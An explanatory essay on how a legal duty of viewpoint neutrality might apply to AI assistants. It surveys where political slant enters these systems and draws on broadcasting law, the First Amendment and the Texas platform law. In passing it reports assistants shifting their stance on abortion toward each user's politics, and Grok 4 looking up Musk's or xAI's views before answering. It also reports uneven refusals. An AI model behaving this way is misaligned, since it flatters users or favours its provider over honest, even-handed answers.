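# What a legal duty of viewpoint neutrality could require of an AI assistant

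## What a neutrality duty would regulate in an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a product that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, estimates that hundreds of millions of people ask these products political questions. Any answer leaves out most of what could have been included, and the choice of sources, arguments and framings can favour one side. Viewpoint neutrality means not favouring one position on a disputed question over its rivals. A legal duty of viewpoint neutrality would make that standard enforceable by a regulator, by a court or under a contract.

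Governments have begun to propose and, in some cases, impose such duties. US federal purchasing rules require "ideological neutrality" in the AI that agencies buy. The Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection agency) has proposed treating hidden ideological steering as deception, and a draft Senate bill would require audits for political bias. Older rules for broadcasters, social media platforms and search engines offer further models.

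Broadcasting rules cover fixed programmes, which a regulator can replay and every viewer saw in the same form. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each user, and may vary it depending on what that user has unintentionally revealed. A neutrality duty therefore has to regulate something broader than a single answer, such as how a company makes the product or the pattern across many answers.

### Five test requests

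Five requests that an ordinary user might type are useful test cases because a rule that works for one can fail for another.

1. "Should my city adopt rent control?" Evidence bears on this question without settling it. Research can show what rent caps do to tenants, landlords and building, but the city still has to decide whose interests weigh more. Someone who thinks the research is decisive will regard a balanced answer as slanted.
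2. "Are humans causing climate change?" The question divides political parties and does not divide climate scientists. Equal space for both sides would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Timoneda, who scored assistants' answers from 0 to 10, set the target at 10 here, for the scientific consensus, and at 4 to 6 for abortion. Any neutrality law needs some such line, and somebody with the authority to draw it.
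3. "Write an op-ed for (or against) a stricter abortion law." The user wants a one-sided text, so balance within the answer spoils the job. The instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) attempt a compromise: the assistant writes the best case that a position's defenders would make, then closes with opposing perspectives. The other place to look for neutrality is in a comparison of the two op-eds, which no single user ever sees side by side.
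4. "What should I read about the immigration bill?" Here the answer is a list, and its slant lies in what makes the list and in what order. Outlets differ in quality as well as in politics, so equal numbers from left and right may mean passing over a better article for a worse one.
5. "Which party should I vote for?" This asks for exactly the judgment that a neutral adviser withholds. A refusal treats the parties alike and leaves the user with nothing. Advice that starts from the user's own priorities is more use, but it sends different users to different parties by design.

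### How an answer gets its slant

A developer builds an assistant in stages, and any stage can introduce bias. In the rent-control request, suppose that caps help sitting tenants stay in their homes but also lead some landlords to take flats off the rental market. An answer can favour either side of the city's debate while using only those two facts.

The model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, so it picks up what writers usually say about rent control. If the collection holds far more articles about evictions than about shrinking supply, the model's answer will tend to put the point about sitting tenants first and give it more space. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured imbalances of this sort in the data behind three open models. They sampled about a million documents and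 used other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5 per cent took a political side, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The models' stances on eight policy issues correlated closely with the stances in their data, at 0.88 on average. Eight issues is a small sample, and the researchers warn that the correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model.

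A model fresh from this stage does not yet behave like an assistant. Timoneda explains that a model asked for the capital of France may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this in post-training. They train the model on requests paired with good replies, then have people rank several candidate answers to the same request and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that ranks high. Someone has to decide what a good political answer looks like. Raters who like an answer to open with the hardship people face will push the tenants' point to the top, and raters who like deference to economists may do the same for the landlords' response.

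Researchers disagree about how much of the slant comes from post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models from seven laboratories before and after post-training. In six of the seven, post-training moved answers on geopolitical questions towards the developer's country or region, and the untuned models were often much closer to neutral. Ceron and colleagues found that the direction of the left-right lean was already present before post-training. They could follow only one model family through every stage, and its political documents were even more lopsided in the post-training data than in the pre-training data, with roughly 4.5 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the two post-training sets they examined. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites earlier work on both sides. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because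 untuned models follow instructions badly and their erratic answers can average out to apparent neutrality. The dispute matters legally because a slant that came from instructions to raters looks more deliberate than one learned from web text.

A neutrality duty would also regulate the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A single line such as "mention effects on housing supply whenever rents come up" would tilt every answer on rent control, and the user would usually never see it. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference to responses. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains two versions of the instructions for the same model, which differ on how to answer a question about voting. The version of 30 October bars the assistant from answering by pointing to the party or candidate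 associated with the user's ideology. The version from ten days later adds a paragraph that requires it to help people decide as fully as it can, and permits it to name a candidate or position that fits their stated views, but never a party.

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly a change to the prompt can alter an assistant's answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, recounts that Grok's answer to how many genders exist was "potentially infinite" on 8 July and two by 11 July. Four days later, xAI went back to an earlier prompt.

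Many assistants also search the web before they answer, a step that engineers call retrieval. If the search returns a tenants' union and two housing charities, the answer will report their views. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites audits of ordinary search engines, which found that news results cluster on a few popular outlets and that the user's wording carries a political lean into the results. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines a service in Iceland that gave 287 answers from web search without once citing RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. A check for political lean alone would have missed this omission, because on one political axis, nationalist against internationalist, the audiences of the outlets the service did cite matched the population on average.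 Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when a user asked for its opinion, searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. xAI addressed this search problem by adding a line to the system prompt.

An assistant can also tilt a debate by refusing. If it writes the tenants' case on request but politely declines to write the landlords', it favours the tenants without saying anything false. Timoneda tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations, in which a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position for users of every political identity and shifted it towards theirs. Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude took one for strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never for other users. (Timoneda counts an answer that sets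 out both sides without choosing as a refusal, so these figures do not mean that Claude turned most people away.) An average would hide these differences, because a system that always refuses and a system that tells each user what they want to hear can both score 5 out of 10.

A user's political identity can affect an assistant's answers even when the current conversation isn't political. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put partisan statements into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked about unrelated topics. The answers shifted with the political views inferred from those statements.

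Last, the model has to choose its words and which facts to include in a short answer. "Caps protect tenants, although some landlords withdraw flats" and "Landlords withdraw flats under caps, although some tenants benefit" rest on the same two findings but differ in emphasis. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) isolated this step. They gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions about news events, and tracked which facts reached the answer. They paid particular attention to slanted facts, which appeared in only one side's account and might sway a reader, whether true or not. In a sample of 500 questions, eight models reproduced between 41 and 66 per cent of each side's slanted facts, so balancing the sources does not keep their slant out of the answer. The evidence that models favour a particular side is much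 weaker, because the gaps between sides were mostly small and their direction changed between model generations. The models were also fairly small by current standards. The five people who labelled a sample of the facts agreed only moderately on which ones were slanted, so a law that needed officials to agree on this could be hard to apply.

Timoneda points out that outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a slanted answer, because developers disclose only part of the process.

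### Four kinds of duty

Laws can respond to this in four ways, and the word "neutrality" gets used for all of them.

A law can forbid discrimination, meaning that the assistant must not treat a position, or a person who holds it, worse than its rivals. Texas has such a rule for social media platforms. This duty is easy to apply to the op-ed request, because an inspector can ask for both op-eds and compare them. It is harder to apply to rent control, because there is only one question and the inspector has to decide how much space each argument deserved before calling the allocation unequal.

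A must-carry duty requires the provider to include material it would rather leave out. This is easy to state and check for a reading list. For example, counting citations would be enough to check a rule that the Icelandic service must cite RÚV. The duty is much less effective once the assistant writes prose, since Lai and colleagues' models were given all three articles and still omitted many of the facts.

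A disclosure duty would require the provider to reveal an assistant's slant, but not to remove it. Publishing system prompts is a modest version. Srinivasan, on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes a narrow duty of "assistant neutrality" that would protect transparency and user choice. Ceron and colleagues also prefer documentation to enforced balance, in their case for training data, arguing that real political neutrality may be unreachable. But a provider can disclose only what it knows. It can publish the instructions it wrote, but it may not know what lean its model picked up from a trillion words of web text, and there may be no unaltered model to compare it with.

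The remaining option is compulsory measurement, in which the provider must submit to a test, or run one and report the score. Even if the law requires no particular score, providers will train towards whatever the test rewards. When Lai and colleagues trained one model to reproduce fewer slanted facts, the share of such facts in its answers fell to about a third of the earlier level, but the answers also lost about half of the neutral information. The model would still have scored better on a test that measured only the share of slanted facts.

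### Who would owe the duty

The developer controls the training text and the post-training. The deployer, the business or body that offers the assistant to users, often writes the system prompt and decides where the assistant may search. Anthropic is both developer and deployer of Claude's own app. It says it trains the model to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and reinforces this through the system prompt in every conversation on Claude.ai. A bank or newspaper that builds a chatbot on the same model can write different instructions. Developers who release a model for anyone to download, as Google does with Gemma, have even less control over how others use it. A law that bound only developers would therefore not cover a deployer who slants an even-handed model. Binding only deployers would hold them responsible for training they cannot inspect.

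The argument for a neutrality duty is strongest for public agencies. When a government runs an information service for its citizens, as in the Icelandic example, the state itself is answering the question about the immigration bill, so a legislature that imposes a duty there restricts no private speaker.

### What the First Amendment restricts

In the United States, a neutrality duty on private companies must comply with the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Because the amendment binds only government, a developer that trains its assistant to favour one party does not violate it, but a legislature that orders the developer to stop may violate the developer's rights. The same limit can apply to officials who act without passing a law. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Missouri's attorney general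 invoked consumer-protection powers in 2025 over how chatbots ranked President Trump. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told the newsletter that the attorney general could not threaten a consumer-protection case to change chatbots' output about the president.

Courts first determine whether a rule is viewpoint-based, content-based or content-neutral. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) applies these standard categories to AI. A viewpoint-based rule restricts one side of an issue, such as "No bot may speak ill of the president," and Sunstein regards the prohibition on such rules as close to absolute. A content-based rule restricts a whole subject, as a ban on all chatbot talk about elections would. These rules normally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest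 and restricts no more speech than that interest requires, and most fail. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, applies whatever the message is, and courts review it more leniently.

A duty of viewpoint neutrality is hard to classify in this scheme. It takes no side on its face, but an official can enforce it only by reading answers and judging whether each position was treated fairly. That makes the duty look content-based, and a politically motivated official could use that judgment to favour a view. According to an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, laws that impose viewpoint neutrality on chatbots are likely to face strict scrutiny and fail.

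That forecast assumes that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which raises the question of whose speech it is. Sunstein doubts that software has rights, so he considers the rights of the people who make and use it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the company is the speaker, because choosing training data, alignment objectives and guardrails is editorial control of the kind the Supreme Court has protected. Those choices also introduce much of the slant, so on his view the Constitution protects what a neutrality law would regulate. The rights may instead belong to users, as people entitled to receive information. Sunstein finds support for this in a 1972 case about a Belgian Marxist whom the government refused a visa. The man had no First Amendment right to enter, but the Court recognised that the American academics who wanted to hear him had rights at stake, although they lost.

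Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues the opposite, that chatbots are interactive services with far weaker protection than social media. On that basis he defends rules that mostly concern age checks, user accounts, parental oversight and transparency, so his argument supports a disclosure duty more than a duty governing how an assistant treats opinions. In an early lawsuit over chatbots and young users, a federal judge let most of the claims against Character.AI and Google go ahead but declined to decide whether the chatbots' output was speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

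## Broadcasting rules on balance: the US fairness doctrine and British due impartiality

Broadcasting is the only medium in which the US Supreme Court has upheld a general duty on private companies to air opposing views on public issues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, enforced that duty, called the fairness doctrine, from 1949 to 1987. Britain has had a comparable duty, due impartiality, since the 1950s and still enforces it.

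### What the fairness doctrine required

The Supreme Court described the doctrine as a twofold duty. A station had to give adequate coverage to public issues, and that coverage had to reflect the opposing views accurately. *Fairness Doctrine*, a history written for Congress (Ruane, 2011), gives nuclear plant construction and workers' rights as examples of issues that could qualify. Stations did not owe each side equal time. The standard was usually called "reasonable balance" (Shu, 2009), and a station could achieve it across its output without putting both sides in one programme.

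The FCC relied on complaints. A listener had to name a specific issue and give grounds for believing that the station's overall programming had neglected one side of it. The commission then asked whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, which left most choices to the station. In the 1970s the American Security Council Education Foundation, a group that wanted a stronger defence policy, sorted a year of statements about national security on CBS television news by viewpoint. It reported a heavy imbalance against its own side. The FCC dismissed the complaint because "national security" covered too many separate issues, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1979. Someone who ran thousands of political prompts through an assistant and complained about the average lean would face the same objection.

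The fairness doctrine's duty to cover public issues led to very few cases. In the best known, from 1976, the FCC faulted a West Virginia radio station for ignoring strip mining, a major local controversy. A similar duty would matter more for an AI assistant. If a law required only balance, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse every political question, and a duty to cover public issues would prohibit that.

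### Red Lion and Tornillo

In 1964 the Rev. Billy James Hargis used a 15-minute broadcast on a Pennsylvania station to attack Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to give it to him free. The station challenged the order, and the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969).

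The Court based its argument on the scarcity of frequencies. More people want to broadcast than the spectrum can hold, and if they all transmitted at once, nobody could hear anything, so the government has to license a few applicants and exclude the rest. Since nobody has a constitutional right to a license, the government may require licensees to share their frequencies with views they would not have aired themselves. The Court put the public's interest in hearing those views above the broadcaster's freedom to leave them out. The stations objected that they would drop controversial subjects to avoid this obligation, but the Court called that danger speculative and added that the FCC could guard against it.

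Five years later the Court decided the opposite for newspapers. A Florida law required any paper that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply free and with equal prominence. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space in the *Miami Herald*, which refused. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court struck the law down unanimously. It reasoned that printing replies takes money and space, so editors would print less about politics. The Court added that even if a reply cost nothing to print, the law would still interfere with the editor's choice of what to publish.

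The justices thus treated the risk that a law would discourage coverage as speculative for radio, but as a reason to strike down a law for newspapers. They did not explain the difference, and the *Tornillo* opinion does not mention *Red Lion*. The opinion discusses at length the claim that most cities had only one newspaper left and that starting another cost too much. The Court accepted that this might be a real problem but still refused to let the state order a paper to print something.

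### The end of the doctrine, and whether it chilled coverage

The FCC had based the fairness doctrine on the premise that limited frequencies and government licensing made each station a "public fiduciary" obliged to present diverse views. By 1985 it was re-examining that premise, and it concluded that the doctrine discouraged controversial programming and that the growth of other outlets had weakened the case for it. Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. In August 1987 the commission abandoned the doctrine in a case about a Syracuse television station that had aired advertisements supporting a nuclear plant.

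The evidence that the doctrine chilled speech is suggestive but thin. Much of what the FCC relied on in 1985 came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone. Political operatives did try to use the doctrine against broadcasters they opposed. *Back to Muzak?* (Gattuso 2007), a paper opposing the doctrine's revival, quotes Bill Ruder, a Democratic consultant and Kennedy administration official, on a strategy to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. The quotation shows intent, but not how many stations gave in. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found in 1997 that news, talk and similar formats had grown from about 7 per cent of AM stations in 1987 to about 28 per cent in 1995. The timing is consistent with a chill having lifted, but AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM in those years and needed something else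 to broadcast.

### Equal time for candidates

The equal-time rule is a separate, much narrower law that is still in force. Section 315 of the Communications Act requires a station that gives airtime to a candidate to offer rival candidates comparable time and placement. A station could run a month of one-sided programmes about rent control without triggering the rule, as long as no candidate appeared.

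In 1959, Congress exempted news programmes, including "bona fide" news interviews, from the equal time rule. To decide whether a show qualifies, the FCC asks whether it is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether its producers choose guests for their newsworthiness rather than to help or harm a candidate. The commission historically read this exemption broadly enough to include *The Tonight Show* (Terry and Ugland, 2026, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*).

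On 21 January 2026 the FCC (2026) changed course, stating that a 2006 ruling on Jay Leno's programme covered only that programme and that it had seen no evidence that any late-night or daytime television talk show now on air would qualify for an exemption. In February its chairman, Brendan Carr, confirmed an investigation of ABC's daytime show *The View*. ABC relies on a 2002 decision that exempted the show, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026). In a May request for public comment, the FCC (2026) called the same document "a letter from an FCC staffer" and asked whether the equal-time statute is constitutional. Carr said that the commission had not decided about the show, according to TheWrap's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Accuses Disney's ABC of 'Misinformation Campaign'*.

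The inquiry had an effect before any ruling. Tani (2026), in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that from February to early July the show had not hosted a single candidate in a competitive midterm race, although it had long been a regular campaign stop. A person familiar with the bookings told him that staff had mentioned the inquiry when they declined to host two congressional candidates. A network source said instead that the show seldom books local politicians. This evidence covers only one programme over five months, but it is the kind that the Court found missing in 1969. It also shows how an apparently almost mechanical rule about comparable airtime can lead to an argument about a producer's motives.

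### What "due" means in the British code

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, writes the British rules under the Communications Act 2003. *Section Five* of its Broadcasting Code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters need not divide time equally or represent every argument. How much balance they must provide depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* had already required the rules to make clear that due impartiality does not mean "absolute neutrality on every issue".

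News on any subject must be duly accurate and duly impartial. Other programmes must be duly impartial only on political or industrial controversies and current public policy. Presenters of these other programmes may argue for a view if the programme, or a linked series, also adequately represents alternative views. On major controversies and major policy matters, broadcasters must include an "appropriately wide range of significant views" and give each due weight. Ofcom lets broadcasters decide how to do this. Its *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) suggest, for example, that a presenter can summarise the case of someone who declined an interview, or challenge a guest.

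The code also bars the company that provides a channel from broadcasting its own opinions on political controversies and public policy. This rule would be easier to apply to AI assistants than most of the others. When Grok 4 looked up what Elon Musk or xAI had said before giving its opinion, it was passing on its provider's views, and an inspector could see that in the search record without first deciding what a balanced answer would be.

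An Ofcom decision about GB News, a British channel with many right-leaning presenters, shows how the regulator judges whether a programme includes a wide enough range of views. In March 2023 two Conservative MPs, Esther McVey and Philip Davies, interviewed the Conservative Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, shortly before his Budget. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, GB News argued that its studio guests were independent, that members of the public had expressed a wide range of opinions, and that the programme was "neither pro nor anti Conservative" because it had aired the divisions within the party. Ofcom found a breach because the Budget was a major policy matter and most of the disagreement in the programme was among people on the right, with only brief references to other parties' views.

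Ofcom therefore considered which significant views were missing, not just how many people disagreed with one another. An assistant that answered the rent-control question with four competing plans for abolishing rent control would fail for the same reason.

GB News won a later dispute over politicians presenting news. The code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders in "news programmes" unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. Ofcom had found that Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, broke this rule in 2023 by presenting breaking news on his GB News show. In February 2025 the High Court overturned the findings, ruling that a current affairs programme does not become a news programme just because it includes some news. Ofcom's guidance of March 2025 therefore applies the general duty of due impartiality when a politician reads news in a current affairs programme, and calls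 for a full analysis of the context.

The ruling matters here because much of the code depends on the type of programme. To classify a programme, Ofcom looks for features such as a newsreader who addresses the audience directly or a running order of short items. An assistant can summarise the morning's news and then write a polemic about it in the same conversation, so a regulator would have to classify each request. This is sometimes easy. The code allows "personal view" programmes that the broadcaster clearly signals at the start, and a user who asks for an op-ed against a stricter abortion law already knows that the text will take a side. The code would still require alternative views in the programme or a linked one, much as Claude is instructed to end such a piece with opposing perspectives.

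### False balance and the climate question

Both broadcasting regimes leave room to avoid false balance on the request "Are humans causing climate change?", but by different means.

The fairness doctrine applied only to controversial issues, so the FCC could decide that an issue had stopped being controversial, as it did with smoking. In 1967 it ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast the health case against cigarettes. After Congress banned cigarette advertisements from the air, tobacco companies wanted time to answer the remaining anti-smoking messages. The FCC replied that stations could reasonably treat the harm as established, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1971. By the same reasoning, a station could have stated that humans are warming the climate without owing time to anyone who denied it, though the policy response would have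 remained controversial.

Under the British code, an assistant could answer the causal question with a plain yes. It might mention that some people dispute this, but the mention would have to be short under "due weight". If the user then asked whether the government should ban petrol cars, the assistant would need to include a range of significant views, because evidence about the cause of warming does not settle who should pay to stop it.

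Ofcom's climate decisions show that when the regulator treats science as settled, programmes other than news can be free to contradict it. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary that denied that humans were causing global warming. Ofcom decided in 2008 that the science had been settled before the broadcast, so the cause of warming was no longer a matter of political controversy and the impartiality rules did not apply to that part of the programme. The accuracy rule did not apply either, because it covers only news. Ofcom did find a breach of impartiality in the final part, about policy towards developing countries, where opinions still differed. In 2018 Ofcom faulted a news programme, BBC Radio 4's *Today*, for an interview in which Nigel Lawson, a former Chancellor, made false claims about climate science and the presenter did not challenge them enough.

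A neutrality duty for assistants that merely excluded settled questions would leave the same gap. It would have to come with a duty of accuracy, which would give the regulator considerably more power.

Someone also has to decide whether a question is settled. In Britain the broadcaster decides first, Ofcom may disagree after a complaint, and the courts can review whether Ofcom acted lawfully. The code's definition of controversy includes issues on which "politicians, industry and/or the media are in debate". A party could therefore reopen a scientific question under the rules by disputing it loudly enough. The "due weight" requirement limits this problem, because a view can be newly controversial and still deserve little time. That safeguard depends on a regulator that governments cannot easily pressure, and the dispute over *The View* suggests that a country should not assume it will have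 one.

### Balance across private conversations

British broadcasters may achieve balance over a series of programmes. The programmes must be editorially linked, appear on the same service, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and aim at a similar audience. The broadcaster should normally make the link clear on air. On major matters, the programmes must be clearly linked and timely.

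Ofcom found that seven programmes shown in 2018 by RT, the Russian state-funded channel, were not duly impartial. Their subjects included the Salisbury poisonings and the war in Syria. RT challenged the findings, arguing that British viewers already knew the dominant account from other media. The High Court rejected the challenge, as did the Court of Appeal in a judgment by Vos (2021). Wiggin explains that linked programmes can supply the missing views, but neither the Act nor the code requires Ofcom to consider unlinked ones.

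An assistant's answers to different users are unlinked in this sense. If it tells one person that rent control works and another that it fails, the answers balance only in the company's logs, because neither person sees both. An average across users would hide this, as it would have in Timoneda's experiment.

A single user's conversations could form a series, with the assistant giving the case for rent control on Monday and the case against it on Thursday. But a broadcaster schedules the second programme, whereas an assistant usually gives the second case only if the user asks for it. The user may also have deleted the first conversation or turned off the memory that would connect the two. The closest equivalent to a linked programme would be an answer that makes one side's case and offers the other side's in a clearly marked follow-up. The provider would still have to show that the follow-up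 was as good as the first answer.

Another standard in the code is better suited to judging patterns across users. Local radio stations need not be impartial in each programme or series, but they must avoid giving "undue prominence" to the views of particular people or bodies across all their programmes on an issue. Ofcom defines undue prominence as a significant imbalance. A regulator could apply this standard to a large sample of an assistant's answers, which would detect an assistant that reliably favours one side but not one that tells users on every side what they want to hear. To obtain the sample, the regulator would need either users' private conversations or its own set of test questions.

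### Whether a few assistants make a scarce medium

The scarcity argument in *Red Lion* is a poor match for AI assistants because it depended on the government having to choose who may speak. No official rations permission to offer an assistant, one company's model does not interfere with another's, and developers can build on models that anyone may download. Someone could argue that there is a new kind of scarcity, since only a few companies make the most widely used assistants and training a leading model costs far more than most rivals can afford. But Tornillo's side described high costs and few competitors in the newspaper business, and the Court held that they did not justify a compulsory reply. The Court later declined to extend the scarcity argument to cable television, although it upheld must-carry rules there on other grounds.

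The argument is weakening even for broadcasting. The Technology Liberation Front's *CRS report on history of fairness doctrine* (2009) quotes Ruane's view that the Supreme Court might abandon it because so many kinds of media have appeared since *Red Lion*. In the proceeding about *The View*, TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, argued that the equal-time provision is probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media and not others. The FCC still justifies equal time by the stations' use of the spectrum, a valuable public resource, and notes that the rule does not apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution. An American legislature seeking to impose a fairness doctrine on assistants would need a different constitutional argument.

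Britain has less need for the scarcity argument. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasters, and Ofcom defends its news rules by pointing to audience trust and the importance of news in a democracy. Those reasons could apply to an assistant that millions of people ask about politics. But Ofcom enforces these rules through licences, which it can revoke, and an assistant's provider does not hold one. Parliament would have to create a licence for assistants or give Ofcom some other power over the companies that offer them.

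## Texas's ban on viewpoint discrimination by platforms, and whether it could reach an assistant

Texas tried to impose a kind of viewpoint neutrality on private companies that hold no licence and use no public spectrum. House Bill 20, enacted in 2021, forbids the largest social media platforms from discriminating against users for their opinions. The Supreme Court considered the law in 2024 alongside a similar one from Florida. An American court judging such a rule for AI assistants would start from that decision.

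### What House Bill 20 forbids

The Texas Legislature's *Discourse on Social Media Platforms* (2021), a chapter of state law, forbids platforms to "censor" people or their posts because of anyone's viewpoint. It protects users' access to other people's posts in the same way. Censoring includes removing, restricting or demoting expression, cutting off the money it earns, denying it equal visibility, or "otherwise discriminat[ing] against" it. The ban also covers opinions that a user has expressed elsewhere. If someone posts only recipes but speaks at a political rally, a platform could not close her account because of the views she expressed there.

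The law does not define "viewpoint", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2021) points out. Texas told the Supreme Court that platforms could still block whole categories of content. On that reading, a platform could remove every post about abortion but could not remove only the posts on one side.

The law has narrow exceptions that let a platform remove unlawful expression, incitement to crime, specific threats that target people for characteristics such as race or religion, and material referred by groups that work against child sexual exploitation. Most racist opinion is lawful in the United States and falls outside these exceptions, so a platform that allowed posts condemning racial segregation could not remove posts defending it.

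Users and the state attorney general can both sue for a court order. A user who wins recovers legal costs, but the chapter does not provide for damages.

Unlike the broadcasting rules, House Bill 20 does not require balance. If users post ten times as many arguments against rent control as for it, the platform may show them in that proportion.

### The precedents behind the law

The Supreme Court had already refused to let Florida order a newspaper to print a candidate's reply, so defenders of House Bill 20 had to show that a platform differs from a newspaper. They relied on common carriage and two of the Court's precedents.

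Common carriage is the old rule that businesses such as railways and telephone companies must serve the whole public on equal terms. A telephone company cannot cut off a customer because of her politics. House Bill 20 includes a finding that the biggest social media sites are common carriers, according to a bill analysis published by the Texas Legislature. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, took a similar view in 2022. It likened platforms to "indispensable conduits" for information, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, and held that removing posts because of their viewpoint was not protected speech.

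In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement under California law that the owner of a private shopping centre admit members of the public who wanted to hand out leaflets. In this case they were high school students with pamphlets and a petition, according to the Congressional Research Service. The owner did not claim that he was expressing anything by running a shopping centre, and he did not object to what the pamphlets said. In 2006 the Court used similar reasoning to uphold a law that made law schools admit military recruiters.

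The two *Turner Broadcasting* decisions concerned a must-carry law, in which Congress required cable companies to reserve some of their channels for local broadcast stations. In 1994 the Court held that choosing which channels to offer is a form of expression, so the government needed a special justification for interfering. In 1997 it accepted the government's justification that local broadcasting might not survive without the law. This was the most useful precedent for Texas, since the cable companies were exercising editorial judgment and still lost. But Congress was protecting local stations whatever their politics, while Texas wanted to change which opinions people saw.

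### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade associations whose members include the owners of Facebook and YouTube, challenged both state laws. The Court ruled on the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

The Supreme Court did not strike down either law. The associations had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole instead of one use of it. To win on First Amendment grounds, they had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. The lower courts had considered little beyond Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filters or customer reviews on Etsy, so the Court sent both cases back.

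The majority nevertheless explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that compiling other people's speech is expressive, whether in a newspaper's opinion page, a parade or a feed. A compiler keeps its First Amendment protection even if it accepts almost everything and excludes only a few messages. When Texas forbids Facebook to demote or remove a post for its viewpoint, the state changes what Facebook has chosen to present. The shopping centre and the law schools had lost their cases because the laws they challenged regulated activity that was not expressive.

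Texas said openly that its law was meant to correct the mix of viewpoints on large platforms. The Court's majority held that this aim could not justify the law even under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. A state may not "un-bias" private expression, though it may use competition law to widen the public's choice of sources.

This is a serious obstacle for neutrality duties on assistants. A legislature that required Claude or ChatGPT to be neutral because they lean left would be giving the reason that Texas gave. It would need some other purpose, such as preventing deception or ensuring that customers receive equal service. (A government that only sets terms for the assistants it buys has more freedom.)

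### What the Court left open about algorithms and AI

The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". It stressed that Facebook and YouTube also enforce written standards about which messages they disfavour, regardless of who the user is. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued that the Court had signalled protection only for choices that enforce such guidelines. McBrien predicted that companies would find it hard to show that other kinds of curation are expressive.

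Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation, in a passage reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that choice even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She then asked about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a large language model decide what is hateful. In that case, it may be unclear whether any person has made an expressive choice.

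Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed only with the decision to send the cases back. He noted that even AI developers often cannot explain their models' decisions, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. In a separate opinion, Thomas suggested that common carriage might still be relevant to some kinds of platform regulation.

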